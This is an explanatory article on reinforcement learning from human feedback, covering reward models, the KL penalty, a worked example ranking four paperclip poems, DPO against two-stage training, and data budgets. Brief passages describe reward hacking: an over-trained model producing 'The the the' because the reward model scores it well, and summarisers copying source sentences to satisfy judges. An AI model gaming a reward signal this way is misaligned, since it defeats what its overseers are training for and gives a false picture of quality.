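# Training language models by choosing among their own answers: candidate sampling, ranking and selection in reinforcement learning from human feedback

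## What the method is and where it came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. Roughly, a language model writes several answers to the same request, a person (or another model) judges which are better, and training makes answers like the better ones more likely. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked out the modern form between 2017 and 2022, first on simulated robots and Atari games and later on text. Most people first encountered it through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

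In reinforcement learning, which is older than RLHF, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to earn more reward next time. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. There is no formula for a good summary or a good poem, so RLHF trains a second model to predict which answers people would choose and uses that model's scores as the reward.

### How a language model produces an answer

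A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Here, "prompt" means the request a person gives the model. Suppose the prompt asks for a line about the sea, and the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to "Grey" as the first word and, if "Grey" comes first, 0.3 to "water" as the second. The probability that the line opens with "Grey water" is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. To write an answer, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws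 a special token that marks the end.

A language model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt usually gives a different answer each time. Long answers rarely repeat, even when the model strongly favors one token at each step. If the likeliest token had a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the answer containing only those tokens would appear about once in 38,000 tries. Changing one word early in an answer also changes the probabilities of every word after it. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws range. Below 1, they concentrate on the likelier tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the likeliest one, so the variety disappears. RLHF needs this variety because it compares several answers to one prompt, called candidates, and the comparison is only useful if they differ.

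### Learning from written answers

After its initial training on web text, a language model continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions, about Germany and Italy.

The usual fix is supervised fine-tuning. People write demonstrations, which are answers for the model to imitate, and training raises the probability the model gives to them. For each token of a demonstration, the training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token, given the prompt and the demonstration so far. It adds these values up and adjusts the model's parameters to make the sum smaller. If training raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, its contribution to the sum falls from 1.61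 to 0.69. The sum usually excludes the prompt's tokens, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them.

Training a model to imitate human demonstrations works well, up to a point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists three ways in which it falls short of training for quality. The training objective does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a harmless synonym. The model learns to imitate poor demonstrations as well as good ones. And in use, the model has to continue its own text, which can drift away from the human text it was trained on. Lambert adds that demonstrations give the model answers to copy but no examples of the kinds of answer to avoid.

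### The loop

RLHF normally takes over from a model that has already had some supervised fine-tuning. It then runs as follows.

1. Sample candidates. The current model writes several answers to a prompt. People need only supply the prompt, and often a user has typed it already.
2. Compare them. A judge reads the candidates and picks the best, or ranks them. Here the method uses up human time. The judge has to be able to tell better from worse, which is often easier than writing well, but does not have to write an answer, mark mistakes or put a number on anything. A model can also do the judging.
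3. Learn a score. A second model, the reward model, trains on these comparisons until it tends to give higher numbers to the candidates that judges preferred. This takes computing and no further human work.
4. Shift the model. The language model answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly one by the name of PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. People supply prompts and nothing else.
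5. Repeat. The changed model writes new candidates, judges compare those, and the reward model trains again on the larger pile of comparisons.

The third step is needed because training involves more answers than people could score in practice. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a language model produce two million practice answers in a training run. For the simplest of their tasks, they used 5,000 human choices, or one for every 400 answers. The reward model makes up for the shortage of human choices by scoring text that no person has read.

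### Policy, reference model and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole answer, so the policy is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over answers.

The reference model is a copy of the policy saved before reinforcement learning began, usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. Its parameters stay fixed so that engineers can measure how far the policy has moved from it.

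They need to measure this because the reward model is only a stand-in for the judges. It trained on comparisons between a certain kind of text, and when the policy wanders off into very different text the scores may no longer mean much. The standard measure of the movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With p for the policy's probabilities and q for the reference model's, both for the same prompt, it is

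KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training the policy gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. Then

KL = 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193.

If the policy had not changed from the reference model, both logarithms would be zero and so would the divergence. Now suppose that the reference model had given A a probability of only 0.01, and the policy again ends at 0.8. The divergence is then 3.19, more than sixteen times as much. It is largest when the policy often gives answers that the reference model would almost never have written. The divergence is also not symmetric. Swapping p and q in the first example gives 0.223 instead of 0.193, so it is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although people who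 train models often call it one.

Summing over every possible answer to a real prompt is infeasible, so, as Lambert explains, the software samples answers from the policy, computes the log-probability of each under both models, and averages the differences. During training it subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward, so that a higher score helps only if it outweighs the penalty for drift.

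Besides guarding against unreliable scores, the KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, as Stiennon and colleagues noted. In two of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks, the judges looked only at style, and the KL penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

### From robot clips to InstructGPT

This line of work began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which involved simulated robots and Atari games but no language model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips of a robot or game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair. A neural network learned a reward from these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. The robot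 or game player trained on that reward without access to the true score.

Researchers had trained systems on human ratings before, but on simpler tasks or with a person giving feedback throughout. This method handled more complex tasks with people giving feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. With 700 human comparisons, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder. On one of them, Qbert, the system never got past the first level even with 5,500 human comparisons, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

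In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in under an hour. They had no ready-made reward function for a backflip, and a person cannot easily demonstrate one on a body with a single leg. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, which announced the work, counts the comparisons as 900 bits of feedback, one for each choice. DeepMind (2017), in its own announcement, justified the work on safety grounds, because specifying a goal in advance and getting it slightly wrong may lead to dangerous behaviour.

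Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text two years later. Their policy and reward model both started from a pretrained language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, so neither had to learn English from the comparisons. They also added a KL penalty, which earlier work on dialogue had used. Judges chose the best of four candidates instead of the better of two, because reading the prompt takes the same time however many candidates follow it. Two of the tasks were to continue a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. After 5,000 choices, judges preferred the new model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The original model had been given some extra training on books, but nobody had written demonstrations of either style.

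The method worked less well for summaries. Models trained on 60,000 human choices learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source. Judges preferred the results to summaries written by people, but this is weak evidence of quality because their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, which is a safe way to avoid errors. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, the researchers and the hired judges picked the same one only 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

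The following year Stiennon and colleagues, an OpenAI team that included several of the same people, returned to summaries and put much of their effort into the judging. They gave the judges detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them comparisons in large batches, retraining the models between batches. The judges now agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs of summaries, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The team collected 64,832 comparisons. This time the starting model was trained on demonstrations, which the team didn't have to commission because Reddit users often add a short summary to their own posts.

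The result was new because the policy outperformed the human demonstrations. Judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size with supervised fine-tuning alone. Some of the advantage came from length, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. The team estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, judges still preferred the summaries of the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the human ones about 65% of the time.

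All of this work had dealt with one narrow task at a time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's system, including requests for stories, lists of ideas, rewrites and answers to questions, and named the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors did the writing and judging. The training prompts fell into three sets.

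| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 candidates |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing beyond the prompt |

InstructGPT began with thousands of expert answers, so the common description of RLHF as doing without them needs some care. It did not need an expert answer for every prompt, though, and its two later stages together used about five prompts for each one in the first. Each ranking also provided many comparisons, since ordering four candidates gives 6 pairs and ordering nine gives 36.

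Even the figure of 12,725 overstates how much people wrote. Contractors supplied 11,295 of those prompts, and early in the project they would write one instruction with several worked examples, which the researchers recombined into several training items. The answers to contractors' prompts averaged 38 tokens, a sentence or two. Still, the method could not easily have skipped this stage, because a model that responds to a question with more questions gives judges little worth ranking.

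Judges preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it was trained from, 85% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Those figures combine the effects of training on demonstrations and on rankings. To separate the two, InstructGPT was compared with the same large model after supervised fine-tuning only, and judges preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the models had learned more than the particular preferences of the contractors who trained them. Ouyang and colleagues nonetheless acknowledged that they had fitted the models to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

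OpenAI described ChatGPT's training as the InstructGPT method with slight changes in how it collected the data. The recipe has since gained many more stages. Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert and others released in 2024, used around a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, most of them written by other language models, and around a million pairs of compared answers. It then went through reinforcement learning on problems, such as those in mathematics, whose answers a program can check. By 2026, this kind of reinforcement learning was taking up a growing share of the computing used to train leading models. According to Lambert, RLHF has become the part of training that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

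## One round worked through with four poems

Suppose someone gives a language model the prompt "Write a short poem about paperclips". The subject comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. In *State of GPT*, a talk at Microsoft's Build conference, Karpathy (2023) asked the audience to imagine being a contractor who has to write a nice haiku about a paperclip for a model to imitate. The contractor might be bad at writing haiku but could still read a few and like some much more than others. Karpathy offered this as a possible reason why training on choices beats training on demonstrations alone, and said that researchers had not agreed on an explanation. In an August 2024 post, *RLHF is just barely RL*, he again argued that judging is easier than writing, using a poem as the example.

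In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different leading model of early 2025, and asks which is better.

The paperclip poems and numbers below are fictional, since Karpathy supplied neither. The sums are simple enough to check on a calculator.

### The poems and the judges

Poem A:

> A paperclip is a small metal object.  
> It holds sheets of paper together.  
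> Paperclips are useful in an office.

Poem B:

> Small bend of silver,  
> keeping the loose pages close  
> until someone reads.

Poem C:

> O paperclip, you grip and do not slip,  
> my papers that are many you do hold,  
> like some small silver paper-holding ship.

Poem D:

> Your letters, after thirty years:  
> I slide the clip away. Its shape  
> stays on the page in rust, still holding.

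A judge might assess these poems using the framework from Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026). Its first criterion is whether a poem keeps to the requested form and theme. It also covers creativity, variety of vocabulary, imagery, literary devices and emotional effect, and includes an overall verdict.

Poem A is on theme but has almost no other merit. Poem C is at least recognizable as an attempt at a poem, but it is clumsy. The ship is there only to rhyme with "slip", and "you do hold" pads out the line. Poem B is a correct haiku of five, seven and five syllables with one mild image. It is hard to fault but not memorable. Poem D starts from the fact that steel clips rust and mark the paper, and uses it to suggest an attachment that has lasted longer than the thing it was attached to. A judge could fairly complain that D is barely about paperclips.

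To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model can write only these four poems. It writes A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%, so the best poem, D, is also the rarest.

Four poems make six pairs. For each pair, 100 judges read both poems and pick the better one, which comes to 600 choices.

- D beats A 88 times, C 82 times and B 73 times.
- B beats A 73 times and C 62 times.
- C beats A 62 times.

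Even in the most lopsided pair, 12 judges out of 100 prefer A to D, perhaps because A is so plainly about paperclips.

### Turning the counts into scores

The next job is to find one number for each poem that accounts for all six results. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual choice for reward models, has this formula:

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y)),

where e is about 2.718. Two poems with the same score each have a chance of 0.5. As the gap widens, the better poem's chance climbs towards 1 but never gets there.

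Inverting the formula gives the gap between two poems' scores as the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. D beat B by 73 to 27, and ln(73/27) is 0.99, so D should score about one point higher than B. B beat A by the same margin, so B should score about one point higher than A. C beat A by 62 to 38, so C should score about half a point (0.49) higher than A. If A's score is 0, then C's is 0.5, B's is 1 and D's is 2. Three of the six results are enough to determine these scores, and the other three can be used to check them.

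| Pair | Gap in score | Predicted chance that the first poem wins | Actual wins out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D against A | 2 | 0.881 | 88 |
| D against C | 1.5 | 0.818 | 82 |
| D against B | 1 | 0.731 | 73 |
| B against A | 1 | 0.731 | 73 |
| B against C | 0.5 | 0.622 | 62 |
| C against A | 0.5 | 0.622 | 62 |

The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to every score would change none of the predictions, so a score of 2 has meaning only in comparison with another score.

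Real judges' choices would not fit the scores so neatly. If D's true chance of beating B were 73%, D could easily win with anywhere from 64 to 82 of 100 new judges. The group's preferences can also be circular, with most judges preferring D to B, most preferring B to A, and most preferring A to D. No set of scores can reproduce that pattern, so training can only find the scores that come closest overall.

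### One update

To update the model, we multiply each poem's starting chance by e to the power of its score. The results add up to 2.284, so we divide each by 2.284 to make the chances add up to 1 again.

| Poem | Starting chance | Score | e^score | Chance × e^score | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 18% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 36% |
| C | 20% | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.330 | 14% |
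| D | 10% | 2 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 32% |

The average score of the model's poems rises from 0.6 (0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2) to about 1.08 with the new chances. If judges compared a random poem from the updated model with a random one from the original, they would prefer the updated model's about 60% of the time, counting a poem against itself as half a win. Researchers tend to report their results as this win rate because it comes directly from judges and doesn't depend on the scores being right.

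The update rule balances raising the average score against staying close to the starting chances. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on tailoring a model's answers to individual users, proves that no other set of chances gives a higher average score after subtracting the KL penalty. The penalty is the KL divergence from the starting chances, 0.25 in this round, multiplied by a weight of 1. Halving the weight would have raised D's chance to 63% in a single step.

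Poem C became less likely even though its score is above zero and its multiplier is 1.65. A poem becomes more likely only if its multiplier is larger than 2.284, which requires a score of at least 0.83. B's score is just above that threshold. B is now the most likely of the four poems, ahead of D, because D started with a much lower probability.

No human wrote a poem during this round. The model already produced D one time in ten, and 600 choices between finished poems were enough to make D more than three times as likely. A, previously the most common poem, became less than half as likely.

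The round could not raise the chance of a fifth poem better than all four, because that chance started at zero and zero multiplied by anything is zero. No judge saw the fifth poem either, so it has no score.

Suppose we relax the first condition and let the model write a poem E once in a thousand tries. E is as far above D as D is above A, which gives it a score of 4. If the training program had that score, one update would raise E's probability from 0.1% to 2.3%. But E can't be scored until the model writes it, which would happen in about one of every 250 batches of four candidates.

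### What a real system does differently

The largest simplification is that every poem the model could write had its own score, based on 300 judgements. A real model can write more poems about paperclips than anyone could read, and most of its users will ask for something else. So the reward model has to generalise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of generalisation: to new answers, to new prompts, and from the judges who took part to the wider population of users.

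A reward model trained on thousands of choices like D over A, across many subjects, may learn to score exact details above flat statements in most cases. Training on its scores could then improve the language model's poems about staplers, even if no judge ever read one.

The reward model may also learn to reward the wrong quality. D is the only one of the four poems with old letters and a sense of loss in it, so we can't tell from these 600 choices alone whether the judges liked its precision or its sadness. A reward model that scored poems on sadness would fit the counts just as well. Comparisons on other prompts can help separate the two.

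The reward model's guess about unseen text can also be wildly wrong. This cannot happen in the four-poem world, which has no unseen text. In a real system, Karpathy warns in his post, a model trained for too long may start answering many prompts with something like "The the the the the", because the reward model happens to give it an excellent score.

A training program also cannot directly set D's probability to 32% in a real model. It samples answers and adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in some of them become more likely. Karpathy's slides for the 2023 talk use three candidates with rewards of 1.0, 0.2 and −1.2. Training makes the first candidate's tokens more likely, the second's slightly more likely and the third's less likely. All the model's answers depend on the same parameters, so making D more likely also changes the probabilities of poems that resemble D, and quite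 possibly of some that don't.

No project could afford 600 judgements for every prompt. A single ranking of the four poems, of the kind InstructGPT's contractors gave, would have covered all six pairs at once. But a ranking of D, B, C, A shows only that D beat A, not whether the margin was 88 to 12 or 51 to 49. A reward model trained on that ranking alone would fit it better the further apart it moved the scores, without limit. It can learn sensible margins only from many comparisons of similar answers, including some with the opposite result.

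The fictional judges also disagree as if they all had the same taste and sometimes made mistakes. Suppose instead that 55 of the 100 think D is the best of the four poems and 45 find it pretentious and rank it last. D now wins each of its three contests by 55 to 45, for a total of 165 wins. If the other results stay the same, B gets 45 wins against D, 73 against A and 62 against C, for a total of 180.

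Halpern and colleagues prove that when every answer can have its own score and every pair gets equal weight, fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers by their total wins. So B, the inoffensive haiku, gets the highest score and the biggest boost from the update, although most judges prefer D to B. Voting theorists call this way of ranking the Borda rule, and its critics usually object that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

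Details that seem clerical can change which poem wins. According to Halpern and colleagues, many projects keep only the majority's verdict on each pair and discard the margin. D would then come first, because it won all three of its contests. D would also overtake B if the model had produced four more near-copies of B. D would beat each copy by 55 to 45 while B would only draw with them, bringing the totals to 385 for D and 380 for B.

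## Deciding whether to collect choices or written answers

A team can pay people to write answers for a model to imitate, or to choose among answers the model has written. The usual argument for collecting choices is that judging is easier than writing, as in Karpathy's haiku example. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the book on RLHF, gives this as one of the core intuitions for why RLHF works so well, and thinks it also holds when models act as judges.

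Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation–verification gap. For example, checking a finished sudoku takes a minute or two, but solving a hard one may take an hour. The idea is old in computer science, where most researchers believe that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly, although nobody has proved it.

### What the argument needs

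Choices are useful only if the model sometimes writes a good answer and the judge can recognise it. In the paperclip example, the model writes poem D one time in ten, so D appears in 34% of batches of four (1 − 0.9⁴). If good poems were as rare as poem E, the judges would spend nearly all their time ranking mediocre ones. If the judges couldn't tell D from A, their choices wouldn't favour D over A, however often D appeared.

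When questions have a right answer, the two kinds of failure can be measured separately. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) compares two rates. Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of K candidates is correct, and the success rate is the share for which the selected candidate is correct. Suppose that 80 questions out of 100 have a correct candidate and selection finds it for 55. The model then failed to produce a correct answer to 20 questions, and selection missed the correct answer to 25. The paper calls those 25 points the "generation-verification gap", so a large gap there is a sign of poor checking. The term more commonly describes how much easier checking is than writing, so a large gap usually means that checking is comparatively easy.

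On some tasks, models are no better at verifying answers than at generating them. For example, a model that doesn't know who directed a film can't check an answer from memory either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports experiments with invented facts in which models verified better than they generated, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts. It also cites one study that found no difference between the two abilities on a set of factual questions, and another in which models sometimes seemed better at generating than at verifying.

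### A puzzle about the reward model

Once a team has comparisons, it can use them in two ways. The two-stage method first trains a reward model, then has the policy generate new candidates and trains it on the reward model's scores. Direct training skips the reward model and adjusts the policy until it favours the preferred answers over the rejected ones. The best-known algorithm for direct training is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

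Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why training through a reward model should work better than training directly on the comparisons. All of the reward model's information about the judges' preferences comes from those same comparisons. The new candidates add no information about those preferences, because no person judges them. This reflects the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory that processing data can lose information but never create it.

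They also prove that under idealised conditions the two routes lead to the same policy. The key assumption is that policies and reward models can express exactly the same set of scoring rules. (A policy counts as a scoring rule because the logarithm of the probability it gives an answer can serve as that answer's score.) The proof also assumes that training always finds the exact optimum. In the simplest version there is no reference model, and a bonus for variety, called entropy, replaces the KL penalty. With σ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model, the two routes are:

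- Direct training: find the policy π that maximises the sum of log σ(log π(winner) − log π(loser)) over all comparisons.
- Two-stage method: find the reward model r that maximises the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), then find the policy with the highest average reward plus entropy.

The policy that solves the last step gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, so its log-probabilities equal the rewards plus a constant. The constant cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, so both routes fit the same formula to the same comparisons.

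For the four poems, probabilities proportional to e^score are 8% for A, 21% for B, 13% for C and 58% for D. Direct training reaches the same probabilities without computing scores. D beat B by 73 to 27, so D must be 2.7 times as likely as B, and the other pairs determine the remaining probabilities. A second theorem shows that, when training uses a reference model, the two-stage method matches DPO if the model can represent the best possible policies. For the poems, both methods give 18%, 36%, 14% and 32%, the same as the earlier update.

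The assumption of equal expressiveness is plausible because teams usually build the reward model from a copy of the language model, replacing the final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number.

### What happened with Reddit summaries

In practice, the two-stage method usually performs better than direct training. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained small open models called Pythia on the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Earlier studies had often used a different algorithm for each method, so either the algorithm or the method could have explained the result. Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss with the same settings for both methods, and started both the reward model and the policy from the same supervised model.

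For the two-stage route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. Only the training pairs differed between the routes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then compared the results with human-written summaries of 600 posts. The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference gives these win rates, averaged over three training runs:

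| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Direct, one pass through the comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Direct, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Two-stage, from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Two-stage, from the directly trained model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

When both methods started from the supervised model and trained for the same number of steps, the two-stage method scored about six points higher than direct training at both sizes. A second pass of direct training did not close the gap. In a separate test, Swamy and colleagues used smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons and found a gap of roughly 10 to 12 points, which stayed about the same throughout.

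The two-stage models might only have become better at scoring well with GPT-4o, so Swamy and colleagues also scored the models on the training objective itself, which rewards fitting the human comparisons and penalises drift. A round of two-stage training still improved on direct training on this measure.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also considers other explanations. One is that direct training may control drift from the reference model less well. The paper acknowledges that this sometimes matters, but both routes in its experiment used the same penalty. Another is that the extra samples make the optimum easier to find even though they contain no new information, much as a few more filled-in squares make a sudoku easier. If so, more samples should help more, but nearly tripling the data in the second stage raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8%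 to 61.2% for the larger.

The two-stage method's advantage might also have come from reward models making better use of varied data, since the human comparisons covered summaries from many sources. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset in which one supervised model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. The advantage remained: direct training reached 56.8%, and a further round of two-stage training raised that to 65.2%.

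A separate reward model generalised better than a policy trained as its own scorer. At 1.4 billion parameters, the reward model gave held-out human choices a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.567 for the policy and 0.5 for guessing. The two models had the same starting point and learned from the same data, so the difference still needs an explanation.

They favour the generation–verification gap as the explanation. A good rule for scoring summaries is simpler than a good rule for writing them, and neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples. To give the first word of a summary the right probability, a policy must in effect take account of every summary that could follow it, whereas a reward model only has to assess the finished text. Once the reward model has learned a simple scoring rule, reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that score well under such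 a rule. If this explanation is right, the two-stage method needs less data, but its advantage should vanish with unlimited comparisons.

When a policy with 6.9 billion parameters wrote up to 25 summaries per post, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters picked the best summary about as well as a reward model with 6.9 billion.

A stricter test is to make writing as easy as judging and see whether the advantage disappears. In the first of two such tests, the researchers asked for two-word summaries, with GPT-4o supplying the comparisons. Direct training scored 21.9%, and a further two-stage round scored 23.2%, a gain of about one point compared with almost ten on full summaries.

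Then they went back to full-length summaries but scored them with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a hidden reference summary appear in the right order. A judge would need to know the reference to apply this rule, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. The two-stage round lowered the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of direct training raised it to 0.358, so the reward model didn't help even though there was still room for improvement.

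These are good tests because the explanation predicted both results in advance. But they cover only summarisation with small models, and the two-word task changed the source of the comparisons as well as the length. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. They expect a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, but did not test this.

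### Written answers against choices

The classic evidence that choices add something to written answers comes from OpenAI's models of 2020 and 2022. In the 2020 work, Stiennon and colleagues compared model summaries head to head with human-written ones and also had judges rate overall quality from 1 to 7. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on choices scored 7 on 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the human-written summaries and 20% for a model of the same size trained only by imitation. Training on choices therefore took the model past the quality of the human examples, which imitation had roughly matched.

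InstructGPT also beat its own imitation-only version. Ouyang and colleagues trained other models on FLAN and T0, two public compilations of language tasks with answers. The FLAN and T0 models won only 30% and 27% of the time, respectively, against the same imitation-only version. Existing written answers may be free, but they are a poor substitute if the tasks don't resemble what users ask for.

These older results don't show how to divide a fixed budget between choices and written answers. The choice-trained models learned from both, and nobody tested how well models would have done if the same total effort had gone into written answers alone.

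Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, trained models of under 10 billion parameters on 100 to 20,000 examples, splitting the total between written answers and comparisons in different proportions. The tasks were summarisation, general helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics. With fewer than 1,000 examples, written answers alone worked best. Above that, the best results came from increasing the share of comparisons as the total grew. On three of the four tasks, models trained on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them written answers, did as well as models trained on 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them written answers.

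Leaving out written answers altogether was a mistake, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often replied with just a word or phrase, and comparisons alone did not teach it to show its working in the required format. Starting with written solutions, which took under 10% of the budget, improved results on mathematics and similar tests by 15–20%.

Judging may not be much cheaper than writing, either. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates for ordinary annotation of $0.50 to $1.00 for a person to write an answer and $0.67 for a person to compare two. An expert's answer would presumably cost far more. They simulated a range of relative prices and found that, after buying some written answers, it was better to spend the rest on comparisons unless the budget was small or writing was much cheaper than judging. All their runs used direct training, so a two-stage method might have got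 more out of the comparisons.

Training on a small set of human choices can make a model worse. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the price of a human comparison at about $1.30 and of a model-made one at one or two cents. They trained three models on each kind, first on the winning answers as demonstrations and then on the pairs. One of them, Qwen-2.5-7B, began with a 41% win rate on Reddit summaries. After training on 230 human comparisons, about $300 worth, its win rate was 20%. It needed about 6,000 comparisons, or $7,800 worth, to return to 41%, and 12,000 to reach 53%.

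Model-made comparisons did at least as well as human ones at every budget where both were tried, up to $1,000. With $13,000 of human comparisons, two of the three trained models beat the best result from model-made comparisons on helpfulness, but none did on summaries. A model also judged the final results, which may have favoured training on another model's choices. Even so, a few hundred human comparisons seem too few to train on.

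Buying human choices on a larger scale is a substantial project. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and much of the early batches discarded. The comparisons should be between candidates from the current model or a closely related one, so a team can't stockpile them for later models as it can with written answers.

### Where written answers or automatic checks serve better

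If the model never succeeds at a task, people should write some answers first. A few hundred may be enough to get the model producing candidates worth comparing. Judges could instead rank the model's failed answers, and Lambert points out that a model can learn from such rankings because the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives, but this is a slow way to reach a right answer.

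When a program can test the answer, as with mathematics problems that have known solutions, there is little reason to pay a judge. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". A program can check the letters and label one poem as chosen and another as rejected, but it can't check whether either poem is good. If the paperclip prompt had asked for a haiku, a syllable counter would have accepted B and rejected D, but it would also have accepted any text with seventeen syllables in the right arrangement.

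Judges who lack expertise in the subject may choose the answer that sounds most convincing. A layperson comparing two explanations of a drug interaction can tell which is clearer, but the clearer one may be wrong. The team then has to pay experts to judge, and if an expert has to work out the correct answer before comparing the candidates, collecting choices saves little over having the expert write the answer.

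### A test before spending money

Fifty prompts typical of what users will ask are enough for a first look. For each prompt, the model writes five candidates, and the team sets one aside at random. Two judges each independently pick the best of the other four. A third person, preferably the most expert available, then compares the first judge's pick with the candidate set aside, without knowing which is which. This takes 150 judgements, which should cost a few hundred dollars.

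The two judges' picks show whether they are looking for the same thing. If they picked at random, they would agree on one prompt in four. Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. Banerjee and colleagues had two people judge the same 50 pairs for each task. The judges agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs (a kappa of 0.58) and 60% of the summary pairs (a kappa of 0.21). With only 50 pairs, two people choosing at random could plausibly agree 60% of the time. If agreement is that low, the team should read the cases where the judges differed, because the instructions may be vague or the candidates too similar to separate.

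The third person's verdicts measure how much selection gains. If the picks are no better than random candidates, they will win about half the time. For the paperclip poems, the picks of a judge who always chose the highest-scoring of four would win 64% of the comparisons, or 32 out of 50. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a half to three-quarters, so a promising but unclear result needs another 50 or 100 prompts.

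For questions with known answers, the team can count correct picks instead. In one experiment in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025), randomly chosen candidates from an 8-billion-parameter model were right 43.7% of the time, and an automatic selection method raised that to 52–54%.

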